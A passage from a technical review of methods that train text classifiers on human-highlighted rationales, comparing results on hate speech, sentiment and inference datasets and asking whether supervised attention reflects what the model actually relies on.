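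Most of the improvement in the third fairness score must come from something in the setup other than the attention loss. The SRA paper presents its score of 0.835 as a clear improvement on the earlier BERT models, but the same network scored 0.817 with no attention loss. The low first score has the same explanation. On the Portuguese dataset HateBRXplain, stronger supervision seems to have reduced fairness somewhat, as the first score fell from 0.92 at a weight of 0.05 to 0.87 at a weight of 20.

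The choice of head hardly mattered. Any of the 12 heads in layer 8, or the average of all the heads in any layer from 6 to 11, gave an agreement between 0.52 and 0.55 and about the same classification quality. If the human pattern fits so many heads and layers equally well, the classifier's decisions may not depend much on their attention.

One test post compared admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Annotators labelled it hate speech and marked words such as "refugees", "rabid" and "foxes". Without supervision, the network gave hate speech a probability of 7% and spread its attention over neutral words. With SRA, its attention moved to the comparison and the probability rose to 39%, but it still labelled the post offensive rather than hate speech.

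### Penalties on words that should not matter

An explanation can also identify words that a classifier should ignore. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross et al.) identifies image regions to ignore. For text, the explanation is usually a list of words whose attribution should be zero.

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, worked on a classifier for toxic Wikipedia comments. It gave the sentence "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%, because words like "gay" occurred mostly in toxic comments. They measured each word's influence with integrated gradients. This technique starts from an uninformative input, moves to the real text in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. The attributions then sum to the total change in the output. Their loss adds a penalty for listed words only:

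penalty = λ × Σ (attribution − target)²

Setting the target to 0 for terms that name social groups changed the two probabilities to 14.1% and 14.4%. On ordinary comments, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also rose slightly, from 0.728 to 0.752. Replacing every group term with the same placeholder made the classifier equally fair, but F1 fell to 0.607, probably because the placeholder also removes useful information.

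Liu and Avci used the same formula for the opposite purpose, setting a target of 1 for a list of toxic words. This clearly raised accuracy when they trained on 1% or 5% of the data. The advantage faded with more data because models trained the ordinary way also learned the toxic words. On the smallest training sets, a rule that flagged every comment containing a listed word did better than either model.

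In Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, the classifier was BERT and the list had 25 group terms, such as "muslim", "black" and "women". The researchers took the list from the most heavily weighted words of a simpler classifier trained on posts from Gab. They measured a word's importance φ by masking it and recording the change in the score for hate speech. To separate the word's own effect from that of its neighbours, they repeated this with different neighbouring words, drawn from a language model, and averaged the results. Training then minimises

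total loss = classification loss + α × Σ φ(w)²

where the sum covers the group terms in the post. Because φ leaves out the effect of particular neighbours, the model can still learn that a group term is hateful in combination with certain other words.

Kennedy and colleagues tested for false alarms on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the terms, assuming that none of the articles contained hate speech.

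| Training on Gab posts | F1 on Gab (%) | Accuracy on New York Times articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Group terms deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Penalty with α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Penalty with α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

Deleting the terms removed about as many false alarms as applying the stronger penalty, but the penalised model found more of the real hate speech, with a recall of 69% against 60% after deletion. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Report*. Their scores on Gab were lower throughout, but the penalty with α = 0.1 again raised both measures by about four points. With sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the original experiment found a gain of three points on news articles and the repeat found a loss of one point, both within the variation between training runs.

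Gradient-based penalties are slow because training needs the gradient of a loss that already contains a gradient. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with contextual decomposition. For a chosen group of words, the technique splits every layer's output into β, which comes from those words, and γ, which covers everything else. It carries both parts forward to the final layer, where β is the score of the chosen words. Computing this score takes a single forward pass, and the penalty is the absolute difference between β and its target. Because the technique can score several words together, a penalty can apply to a combination of words without applying to each word individually.

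In their text experiments, Rieger and colleagues planted shortcut words in film-review snippets from SST and penalised the model for relying on them. The model was a recurrent network, an older design that processes text one word at a time.

| Planted shortcut | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "text" in positive and "video" in negative snippets | 56.6 | 75.4 |
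| "the" in one class and "a" in the other | 57.8 | 68.2 |
| "she" in positive and "he" in negative snippets | 64.2 | 78.0 |

The test snippets did not contain the planted pattern, and the pronoun figures cover only snippets with "he" or "she". The gains are large, but the researchers knew exactly which words to penalise because they had planted them.

A simpler way to make a classifier ignore words is to delete them from the training data and retrain. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, describes a 2016 experiment in which crowd workers looked at LIME explanations for ten predictions and picked out words that should not have influenced them. The researchers removed those words from the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. The classifier generalised better after each of three rounds. This method works with any attribution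 technique because the attributions don't have to be differentiable.

#### How "ignore this" differs from "use this"

The obvious target score for a word the classifier should ignore is zero, but a word it should use has no obvious target, because nobody knows how much of the output "dull" should account for. Liu and Avci's target of 1 has the mismatch described earlier, since two toxic words in a comment can both reach 1 only if other words get negative scores.

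Penalizing known shortcuts does not stop the model from replacing them with new ones. After Kennedy and colleagues applied their penalty, "muslim" dropped 1,855 places in the ranking of words by importance. "Poisoned" and "blamed" rose into the top 20, but so did "stayed", which climbed 5,606 places, and "ought". Marking the proper evidence can work against shortcuts that nobody has noticed, especially with attention, where the weights add up to a fixed total and raising one word's weight lowers the others. But this also lowers the weight of valid evidence that the annotator left unmarked.

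Liu and Avci also point out that their classifier will ignore a group term even when someone uses it as an insult.

### Predicting or selecting the rationale

Multi-task learning trains the model to predict the highlights as a second output and adds the cross-entropy of that output to the total loss. This is meant to make the shared layers represent the evidence better, since they have to serve both tasks. Hartmann and Sonntag found only one direct comparison with an explanation loss. In that 2022 comparison, multi-task learning needed more examples and did slightly worse.

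Masked Rationale Prediction, a 2022 method, trains BERT on the two tasks in sequence. BERT first receives a post with some of its human marks hidden and learns to fill them in, then trains on the labels. According to the figures in the SRA paper, the method reached an accuracy of 0.704 on HateXplain, compared with 0.690 for BERT trained only on labels and 0.696 for SRA. It also had the best fairness scores of the BERT models. But its attention scored only 0.141 for agreement with the human marks, compared with 0.539 for SRA. Differences in setup may explain some of this, as they did for SRA's fairness, though a model can apparently benefit from rationales without displaying them in its attention.

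Zaidan and colleagues had already proposed a version of the idea in 2007. They suggested choosing the classifier's weights to maximise

p(label | text) × p(highlights | text, label, weights)

The second factor is a model of the annotator, like the one in *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008). The annotator should be more likely to highlight a word if the classifier gives it a large weight, but people also run out of patience, mark passages carelessly or favour certain kinds of evidence. Such a model can allow for evidence that the annotator skipped.

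A pipeline goes further by training a first model on the human highlights to select words, then having a second model predict the label from those words alone. Hartmann and Sonntag note that researchers introduced pipelines to make models easier to interpret, not more accurate. For a new text, the second model receives only the words the first one selects. If the first model drops "dull" from the example review, the second has to predict the label from "Nolan film is".

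Zaidan and colleagues trained one SVM on only the highlighted passages and another on the reviews with those passages removed. They tested both on complete reviews, and the SVM trained on the highlights did worse. This shows that the unmarked text contains a lot of usable evidence, which a classifier could lose if it saw only the highlights. The experiment doesn't quite test a pipeline, which would also select passages from the test reviews.

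An earlier SVM for the medical articles, one of the strong competitors in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, first predicted which sentences were rationales. It then passed features from those sentences to a classifier that also had access to the whole article.

### What each method costs

| Method | Annotation | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast examples | Highlighted passages in at least some texts | One extra training example per passage |
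| Sentence weights | Marked sentences | A second training stage |
| Attention supervision | Marked tokens | Very little, as the model computes attention anyway |
| Penalty with masking | One word list | 2.5 to 4 times the training time |
| Penalty with integrated gradients | One word list | 6 to 30 times the training time |
| Penalty with contextual decomposition | One word list or rule | A small, fixed amount of extra memory |
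| Predicting the rationale | Marked tokens, possibly in more texts | A second output, used only in training |
| Selecting, then classifying | Marked tokens | Two models, in training and in use |

The times for masking come from Kennedy and colleagues, and the lower figure is for their simpler variant, which does not use the changed neighbours. Liu and Avci's training time rose from one minute to 30 with 50 steps of integrated gradients, and to six with 10 steps. They could also apply their penalty to an already trained classifier, and two more passes over the data removed most of the bias.

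The word lists take by far the least annotation effort. Kennedy and colleagues used a list of 25 terms for 24,353 training posts. Highlighting takes longer, and how much longer depends on the person. Of the four people Zaidan and colleagues timed, three took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long to label and highlight a review as to only label it, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long.

Annotators could instead spend that time labelling more reviews. With 800 highlighted reviews, Zaidan and colleagues' SVM reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for an ordinary SVM trained on 1,600 labelled reviews. If highlighting doubles the time per review, the two training sets take about equally long to annotate, and highlighting was a slightly better use of the time than labelling more reviews. Highlighting only 400 of the 800 reviews gave 89.2% in about three quarters of the time.

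## Do highlighted words make text classifiers more accurate?

Highlighted words often make text classifiers more accurate when labelled texts are scarce, but the gains are usually small with large training sets. Gao and colleagues write in their survey that most studies found encouraging results, both for explanations and for performance on unseen data. But Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, judged that earlier methods had generally failed to raise accuracy significantly.

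"More accurate" can mean higher accuracy on in-distribution data, the same accuracy from fewer labels, or higher accuracy on out-of-distribution data, and a method can achieve one of these without the others. Training the same model with different random seeds also usually produces slightly different accuracies, so a half-point gain is weak evidence of improvement if it comes from a single run but can be reliable if it is averaged over 25.

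### Accuracy on familiar data

Carton, Kanoria and Tan jointly trained a pipeline of two BERT models. The first model selects words, and the usual loss rewards it for matching the human highlights token by token, which they argue is the wrong goal.

The accuracy of a BERT model trained on whole texts from MultiRC rose from 68% to 74% when it was given only the human highlights, so a perfect selector would be useful. The gain disappeared once about 40% of the highlighted words were missing, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. Token-by-token matching nevertheless counts a missing word and an irrelevant one as equal errors. It also favors selectors that mark few words, because highlights cover only 52 of the 336 tokens in an average MultiRC text, and a selector that marks nothing already labels about 85% of them correctly.

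The highlights also vary in quality. Given only the highlights, BERT predicted the wrong label for 26% of the MultiRC examples. For about a quarter of these, it had predicted the right label from the full text.

Carton and colleagues tried four changes to the pipeline:

- They made missing a highlighted word up to five times as costly as including a wrong one.
- They made the first model select whole sentences.
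- They let the second model read the whole text, with each word tagged as selected or not.
- They ignored any human highlights from which the second model could not predict the right label.

For the first change, the explanation loss for a text of n tokens becomes

explanation loss = (1/n) Σ (1 + λrᵢ) × cross-entropy(rᵢ, pᵢ)

where rᵢ is 1 for a highlighted token and 0 for any other, and pᵢ is the predicted probability that a person highlighted it. With λ at 4, an error on a highlighted token counts five times.

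| Dataset | BERT, labels only (%) | Pipeline, token-by-token matching (%) | Pipeline, best changed version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

The best version on MultiRC used the first three changes. It found 78% of the highlighted words, compared with 53% for the ordinary pipeline. Ignoring unhelpful highlights did not help on any dataset, possibly because it left too few highlights to train on.

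These gains are probably smaller than they look. The last column shows the best of 72 versions, or of 36 for e-SNLI, and Carton and colleagues don't say how many seeds they used. The highest of 72 results would probably beat the baseline even if the changes did nothing. A significance test supports the gains on MultiRC and FEVER but not the one on e-SNLI. However, the test compares two finished models on the same examples, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs. Their regression over all the versions is better evidence. Its estimates for MultiRC are gains of 1.7 points from the heavier weighting, 1.5 from whole sentences and 1.2 from the tags. But these are improvements on a pipeline that started about a point below plain BERT.

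A model can select better evidence without predicting labels more accurately. In an earlier experiment on MultiRC, *Why do you think that?* (2020), training on the highlights did not change the best accuracy. But among the answers that the model correctly rejected, the share of selected sentences that matched the human evidence rose from 36% to 80%.

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) made the most precise measurement in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*. They trained BERT on about 550,000 e-SNLI pairs and supervised three of the 12 attention heads in its last layer. They trained these heads to divide their attention evenly among words taken from the annotators' highlights and written explanations. Averaged over 25 seeds, accuracy on the standard test rose from 89.77% to 90.17%. They don't report standard deviations, but the p-value for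 this gain is below 10⁻⁸, so it is almost certainly real. It amounts to four more correct answers in 1,000.

Joshi and colleagues found even less improvement on sentiment. Their baseline, a BERT-like model for long texts, labelled 94.2% of SST snippets correctly over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They combined three attribution techniques with six explanation losses, and the accuracy of all 18 versions was within one standard deviation of the baseline's. On e-SNLI, the baseline's F1 was 76.2. Several versions that used input-times-gradient for attribution scored almost three points higher, while some other versions scored lower than the baseline. Joshi and colleagues considered none of the in-distribution gains significant.

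### The same accuracy from fewer labels

The case for highlights is stronger with small training sets. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) measures an explanation's value by how much it helps a student model learn to imitate a teacher. The student is given the explanations in training but not in testing, so it cannot get the test answers from them. In one experiment, the teachers were the people who annotated the 2007 film reviews, and the student was BERT.

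| Training reviews | Labels only (%) | Predicting the highlights as a second task (%) | Supervised attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 81.5 |
| 900 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| 1,200 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 |

A classifier trained with supervised attention on 600 highlighted reviews was slightly more accurate than one trained on 1,200 reviews that only had labels. Zaidan and colleagues found a similar trade-off between highlights and extra labeled reviews with their SVM. The gain from highlights fell from 6.0 points to 2.9 as the training set doubled. In a question-answering test that used a model as the teacher, the gain from a related method also shrank with more data, from 7.9 points with 250 examples to 2.9 with 4,000 and zero with 16,000.

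Pruthi and colleagues don't report how much these accuracies varied between runs, though six points would be a lot for chance alone. The weak baseline is a greater concern. Even the best student, at 84.0%, was less accurate than Zaidan and colleagues' ordinary SVM, which reached 88.5% with 1,600 training reviews. Some of the gain may come from improving a model that handled long reviews poorly.

Joshi and colleagues compared labels and highlights by annotation time. Mechanical Turk workers took an average of 141 seconds to label an SST snippet, 110 seconds to highlight one whose label they already knew, and 263 seconds to do both. The researchers then simulated up to 48 hours of further annotation, starting from 1,000 labelled snippets.

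Joshi and colleagues report that, on reviews from other sources, half an hour of highlighting helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling. But that compares only 16 highlighted snippets with 615 newly labelled ones, and it is hard to see how highlighting 16 snippets out of 1,000 could help so much. On the contrast sets, half an hour of highlighting raised the score on film reviews only from 71.8% to 72.2%, with standard deviations of four to seven points. Forty-eight hours of labelling raised it to 77.1%, and the same time spent on labels and highlights together raised it to 78.7%. They suspect that small batches of new labels did badly because the new annotators judged differently from the original ones.

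They also varied how many training snippets had highlights. The table shows accuracy on a dataset of long film reviews that the model had not trained on.

| Snippets with highlights | Chosen at random (%) | Chosen by low attribution scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| 5% | 92.4 | 96.5 |
| 15% | 86.2 | 95.3 |
| 50% | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| All | 95.5 | 95.5 |

The second method picks snippets for which even the ordinary model's highest attribution scores are low. It did better than random choice, but its accuracy fell as more highlights were added. Neither column shows the steady rise one would expect if each highlight added information, so differences between training runs probably account for much of the variation.

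### Accuracy on other data

The table gives OOD results from two studies that used very different numbers of seeds. The results from Joshi and colleagues are for input-times-gradient with mean absolute error, one of their better versions on sentiment, with standard deviations over three seeds. All scores are accuracies except Joshi and colleagues' MNLI scores, which are F1.

| Study | Training data | Test data | Labels only | With highlights |
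|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | SST | Amazon product reviews | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.0 ± 0.3 |
| Joshi and colleagues | SST | Yelp restaurant reviews | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 94.6 ± 0.3 |
| Joshi and colleagues | SST | Long film reviews | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 95.5 ± 1.3 |
| Joshi and colleagues | e-SNLI | MNLI | 46.2 ± 4.4 | 52.4 ± 4.5 |
| Stacey and colleagues | e-SNLI | MNLI | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| Stacey and colleagues | e-SNLI | SNLI-hard | 79.4 | 80.2 |
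| Stacey and colleagues | e-SNLI | HANS | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| Stacey and colleagues | e-SNLI | ANLI | 31.8 | 31.4 |

Joshi and colleagues' gains are larger but much less certain. The gain of 5.7 points on long film reviews is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation. They name this version as an example of significant improvement, but when their own test, Welch's t-test, is applied to their means and standard deviations, none of the version's four rows reaches the 5% level. Some other versions gained up to 9.1 points on MNLI, which does pass the test, but the baseline there was weak. Stacey and colleagues' BERT, also trained on e-SNLI pairs, scored 72.3% on MNLI without highlights, 26 points higher than that baseline. The two studies use different measures, but this probably doesn't explain the gap.

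Highlights on individual snippets may not be necessary for classifying sentiment. When Joshi and colleagues replaced them with general lists of sentiment words, accuracy was 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on long film reviews, about the same as with the highlights. On the contrast sets, accuracy was 83.5% with the lists, 81.5% with the highlights and 73.9% for the baseline. The lists did worse on the functional tests, where only one version trained with a word list beat the baseline. For sentence pairs, highlights raised the contrast-set score only from 16.8% to 17.5%.

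Stacey and colleagues found gains of about one point over 25 seeds, plausibly because the model compared the two sentences in each SNLI pair more. Annotators' habits often make it possible to guess a pair's label from the second sentence alone. The gain was twice as large on SNLI-hard, which contains the test pairs for which this guess fails, as on the full test set. Supervising all 12 heads also raised the share of attention on the first sentence and the marker after it from 23% to 51%. This shift fits the explanation too, though Ferreira, Titov and Aziz took up the question in 2024 of whether attention reveals what a classifier uses.

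The result on HANS, a set of pairs designed so that guessing from sentence structure fails, is less certain because it is not statistically significant after correcting for tests on seven datasets. There was no gain on ANLI, whose pairs people wrote to fool models.

Higher accuracy on data like the training set doesn't imply higher accuracy on other data. Stacey and colleagues also retrained LIREx, a pipeline of four models that writes explanations before choosing a label. Over five seeds, LIREx gained 1.0 point on SNLI, more than their own method did, but lost 0.9 on MNLI.

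#### Resistance to distracting text

A model that selects its evidence before choosing a label should in principle be able to leave out irrelevant text. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this by inserting a misleading sentence into each test text. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", the added sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried", which resembles the claim but is irrelevant to it.

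The study compared BERT models that read the whole text with pipelines that select sentences first, each with and without training on marked sentences. The table shows the score on the original texts, then on the same texts with the added sentence. SQuAD is a question-answering dataset scored by F1, and its marked sentences are the ones that contain the answers.

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
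|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, labels only | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 |
| Reads everything, with marked sentences | 91.9 → 77.1 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 87.0 → 57.3 |
| Selects first, labels only | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| Selects first, with marked sentences | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

On the original texts, the highlights improved the pipelines' scores by 2.4 to 9.4 points and changed little for the models that read everything. With the added sentence, pipelines trained with and without highlights scored nearly the same. The supervised pipelines lost more, as Chen and colleagues stress, but they had also started higher. The figures are reported without the number of seeds or a spread, so differences of a point may be due to chance.

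The supervised pipeline was better at finding the evidence people had marked, but it also selected misleading sentences more often. On MultiRC, its agreement with the marks on the original texts was 36.1, compared with 15.8 without supervision, but it selected the misleading sentence 59% of the time, compared with 36%. Marked sentences often share words with the question, and so do the misleading ones, so the selector may have learned to look for shared words.

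Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalised the selector for choosing them. This raised the supervised pipeline's accuracy on distracting FEVER texts from 81.4% to 86.1%, whereas marking the evidence had not helped.

### What happens with random highlights?

An explanation loss can improve accuracy even when the explanations are uninformative, because almost any constraint on a model can reduce overfitting. Training a control model on random explanations shows whether the gain depends on what the explanations contain.

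Stacey and colleagues shuffled the attention targets within each sentence, so that the same amount of attention went to arbitrary words. Accuracy on SNLI fell to 89.50%, below the 89.77% of the model trained without attention supervision. On MNLI it fell by about a point, whereas real explanations had raised it by about a point. The gain from this method therefore does not come from constraining attention alone.

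The results of the control in Pruthi and colleagues' work were less uniform. The teacher was a BERT classifier of film reviews, and the explanations were the 10% of tokens scored highest by various attribution techniques. For a BERT student with supervised attention and 1,000 reviews, accuracy at imitating the teacher was 91.5% without explanations, 90.6% with random tokens and 93.9% with the teacher's attention. But a recurrent network that learned to predict the marked tokens as a second task, using 4,000 reviews, scored 71.1% without explanations, 75.8% with random tokens and 78.1% with the teacher's attention, so random tokens produced two thirds of the gain. With 8,000 reviews, they produced 1.3 points of a 3.2-point gain.

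Pruthi and colleagues also unmarked more and more of the words that humans had highlighted. The student's accuracy fell as more words were unmarked, with a correlation of −0.72, which again suggests that the content of the highlights matters when a BERT model learns through its attention. The content of free-text explanations seems to matter too. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022), a model trained to write explanations was less robust when the training explanations belonged to other examples.

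Neither Carton and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues trained a control model on random highlights, and Joshi and colleagues did not do so in their main experiments. Some of their gains could therefore come from adding an extra loss of any kind.

### The trade-off between accuracy and plausibility

Some researchers want more plausible explanations and merely hope to keep the accuracy. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, measured how much accuracy this costs. Their loss doesn't contain an attribution. It compares the score s that the model gives the correct class when it sees only the highlighted words, h, with the scores for two random selections of words from the same text, a and b:

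rationale loss = −ln [ exp(s(h)) / (exp(s(h)) + exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b))) ]

If all three scores are equal, the loss is 1.10. If the highlighted words score 2 higher than both random selections, it falls to 0.24. The total loss is

total loss = w × cross-entropy + (1 − w) × rationale loss

Resck and colleagues trained 30 models with different values of w and plotted each model's accuracy against its plausibility, measured as the agreement between LIME explanations and human highlights. At w = 1 the model is an ordinary classifier. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on HateXplain, lowering w at first raises plausibility with almost no loss of accuracy. Lowering it further reduces accuracy more, and close to w = 0 both measures get worse because the model hardly learns from whole posts.

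The useful part of such a curve is the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Which of them is best depends on how much accuracy a user would give up for better explanations.

Adding the rationale loss usually raises cross-entropy on the training data, because ordinary training already finds the lowest value the model can reach. Test accuracy can still rise or fall, as it did here. The table shows the change in percentage points for the model that Resck and colleagues chose from each curve.

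| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | DistilBERT | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| HateXplain | Logistic regression on word frequencies | −9.4 | +7.0 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Film reviews | Logistic regression on word frequencies | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Tweets labelled by sentiment | DistilBERT | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Tweets labelled by sentiment | Logistic regression on word frequencies | +0.2 | +0.4 |

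These results don't vary between seeds because only the last layer is trained, by a deterministic procedure. But they still depend on which texts are in the test set. On film reviews, a change of 0.3 points is about one review out of 360. Resck and colleagues also picked the models by eye from curves drawn on the test data, which makes the trade-off look somewhat better than a user could expect.

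They also tested the HateXplain model on another collection of hateful tweets. The chosen DistilBERT model gained 0.5 points on those tweets but lost 0.8 on HateXplain. At another point on the curve, the model gained 1.3 points and lost 3.6. One would expect this pattern if the highlights steer the model away from shortcuts, but it comes from one model and one pair of datasets.

### Do the gains persist in newer models?

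The gain is smaller with a stronger model. When Stacey and colleagues applied their method to DeBERTa, a more accurate successor to BERT, accuracy on SNLI rose only from 92.59% to 92.69%, a quarter of the gain with BERT.

A more recent test, *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025), used cancer pathology reports to train two classifiers to identify where a cancer started. Each classifier trained on 87,252 reports, either alone or with 96,679 rationales added as training texts. The rationales clearly helped one classifier, but the other did not improve meaningfully unless the researchers kept only the rationales that were sufficient for the label. Adding 96,679 full reports instead gave the best results for both classifiers. This is unsurprising because a full report contains more information than an excerpt, but it is the relevant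 comparison for a hospital that can obtain more labelled reports.

The experiments of 2020 to 2024 used models far smaller than today's large language models. The gains from highlights tended to shrink with more training data, and Stacey and colleagues' gain shrank with a better starting model. Large language models are trained on more data and are better starting models, so highlights will probably improve their accuracy less. This prediction extrapolates from smaller models and may not hold for specialised tasks where the model lacks the annotators' knowledge.

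## Does a supervised classifier rely on the words it appears to rely on?

A classifier trained with human-highlighted words can appear to rely on them much more than it does. In 2024, Ferreira and colleagues found that this training made top-layer attention agree far better with the highlighted words, while other estimates of which words the classifier used hardly changed. They also found ways to make the classifier rely more on the highlighted words, but these lowered its accuracy.

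### How the test worked

Earlier studies had mostly checked the attributions that training had guided. A better score on those attributions shows only that training lowered the loss. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also applied attribution techniques that played no part in training. If the classifier relied more on the marked words, those techniques should show it too.

The researchers trained a BERT-like model on 6,920 snippets from SST, using the rationales that Carton and colleagues had built from SST's phrase ratings. They ran each version of the training with 15 random seeds. The out-of-distribution tests used 399 long film reviews with human highlights, and 5,000 reviews each from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon's film and television section. The researchers also marked the evidence in 50 Yelp reviews by correcting a language model's draft annotations.

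The explanation loss guided one of three attributions: top-layer attention, attention rollout or input-times-gradient. Top-layer attention is local, while the other two are global, spanning all the layers.

Two other global techniques, ALTI and DecompX, served only as checks. ALTI estimates how much each token contributes to the vectors in the next layer, then combines the layers much as rollout does. DecompX splits every vector into the parts that come from each input token and carries those parts through the whole network, with or without the final classification layer. In removal tests on the ordinary classifier, ALTI and both versions of DecompX were more faithful than the three guided techniques.

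The area under the ROC curve (AUC), scaled here from 0 to 100, measures how well the attributions agree with the human marks. It gives the percentage chance that a randomly chosen marked token has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random attributions would give 50.

### Attention changed and little else did

The table shows agreement on SST validation snippets, averaged over the 15 seeds.

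| Attribution technique | Trained on labels only | Trained with guided top-layer attention |
|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention (guided) | 35.6 | 78.6 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Input-times-gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| DecompX with the final layer | 58.5 | 58.4 |
| DecompX without the final layer | 57.5 | 57.8 |

Agreement with the human marks rose by 43 points for top-layer attention and by 5.5 for ALTI. The ALTI gain is too large to be chance, given standard deviations of under three points over 15 seeds, so reliance may have changed slightly. But DecompX, which takes more of the network into account, shows no such change. When attributions were compared at each layer, only those at the top came closer to the human marks.

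Ferreira and colleagues also compared how the supervised and ordinary classifiers ranked the words of the same text. As a baseline, they used the disagreement between two ordinary classifiers with different seeds. By every technique except top-layer attention, the rankings from a supervised and an ordinary classifier were about as similar as those from two ordinary classifiers.

In a related result for hate speech detection, supervising BERT's attention made it a worse guide than LIME to the words that mattered. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports removal tests for BERT with and without Mathew and colleagues' attention supervision. Without supervision, attention and LIME picked out about equally influential words, with comprehensiveness of 0.447 and 0.436. With it, attention scored 0.424 and LIME 0.500.

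#### How the lower layers can go on using other words

Suppose a two-layer transformer classifies "Nolan film is dull". To simplify the arithmetic, we ignore "film" and "is". In the lower layer, the position of "dull" gives 80% of its attention to "Nolan" and 20% to itself, while "Nolan" and the start-of-text marker each attend only to themselves. In the top layer, the start marker, whose vector determines the label, gives 90% of its attention to the position of "dull" and 10% to "Nolan".

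Top-layer attention is then 0.9 for "dull" and 0.1 for "Nolan". A person marked only "dull", so the mean absolute error is just 0.1.

A transformer adds each position's old vector to what it takes from the other positions, so rollout counts the old vector as half of the new one. Under this assumption, the vector at "dull" is 60% "dull" and 40% "Nolan" when it leaves the lower layer. Multiplying through both layers and leaving out the start marker gives 0.54 for "dull" and 0.46 for "Nolan", which raises the error to 0.46.

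An explanation loss on top-layer attention would barely object to this network. A loss on rollout would object strongly, and training could lower it only by changing the lower layer as well. Ferreira and colleagues make the same point with derivatives. They write rollout at layer *l* as

a(l) = ρ(h(l), h(l−1), a(l−1))

where h stands for the token vectors and a(l−1) is rollout one layer down. The gradient of a(l) therefore contains the gradient of a(l−1), which contains that of a(l−2), and so on down to the first layer. Top-layer attention has no such term. Its gradient still reaches the lower layers through the token vectors, but nothing in the loss stops those layers from mixing "Nolan" into "dull".

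### Forcing the explanation loss down

With the usual joint loss, guiding a global technique raised agreement only slightly, from 27.9 to 28.7 when the loss guided rollout and from 50.7 to 53.8 when it guided input-times-gradient.

To find out why, the researchers trained some models on the explanation loss alone, which shows how low that loss can go. For rollout it reached 0.032, compared with 0.064 in joint training. For attention the two values were much closer, at 0.030 and 0.040. The researchers had chosen the settings for joint training by the classification loss, which favours models that leave the explanation loss high when it is hard to reduce. Raising the weight α as far as 100 lowered the explanation loss but increased cross-entropy, more so with rollout than with attention.

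They then turned the problem into constrained optimisation:

minimise the prediction loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

The bound b is close to the lowest value the explanation loss can reach, 0.031 on the validation data for rollout. During training, the method increases the weight α while the explanation loss is above b and decreases it once the loss is below b.

The table gives agreement on SST for the guided technique and for DecompX without the final layer, a technique not used in the loss. The last column is the mean F1 over the four large OOD sets.

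| Training | Agreement, guided technique | Agreement, DecompX | F1 on SST test | Mean OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | – | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Attention, joint | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Rollout, joint | 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Input-times-gradient, joint | 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, constrained | 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
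| Input-times-gradient, constrained | 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

Constrained rollout is the clearest case of a classifier changing which words it relies on. All six measures moved towards the human marks, with DecompX moving by 24 points, but F1 fell by about three points on SST and two on out-of-distribution data. Constrained input-times-gradient did worse and was erratic. Both losses fell in only about one seed in three, and F1 on the long film reviews was 75.8 with a standard deviation of 15.

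Constraining the attention made it match the rationales even better, but the DecompX scores still did not change, and the small OOD gain disappeared. If human-like attention had caused that gain, one would expect the gain to grow as the match improved.

### What explains the OOD gains?

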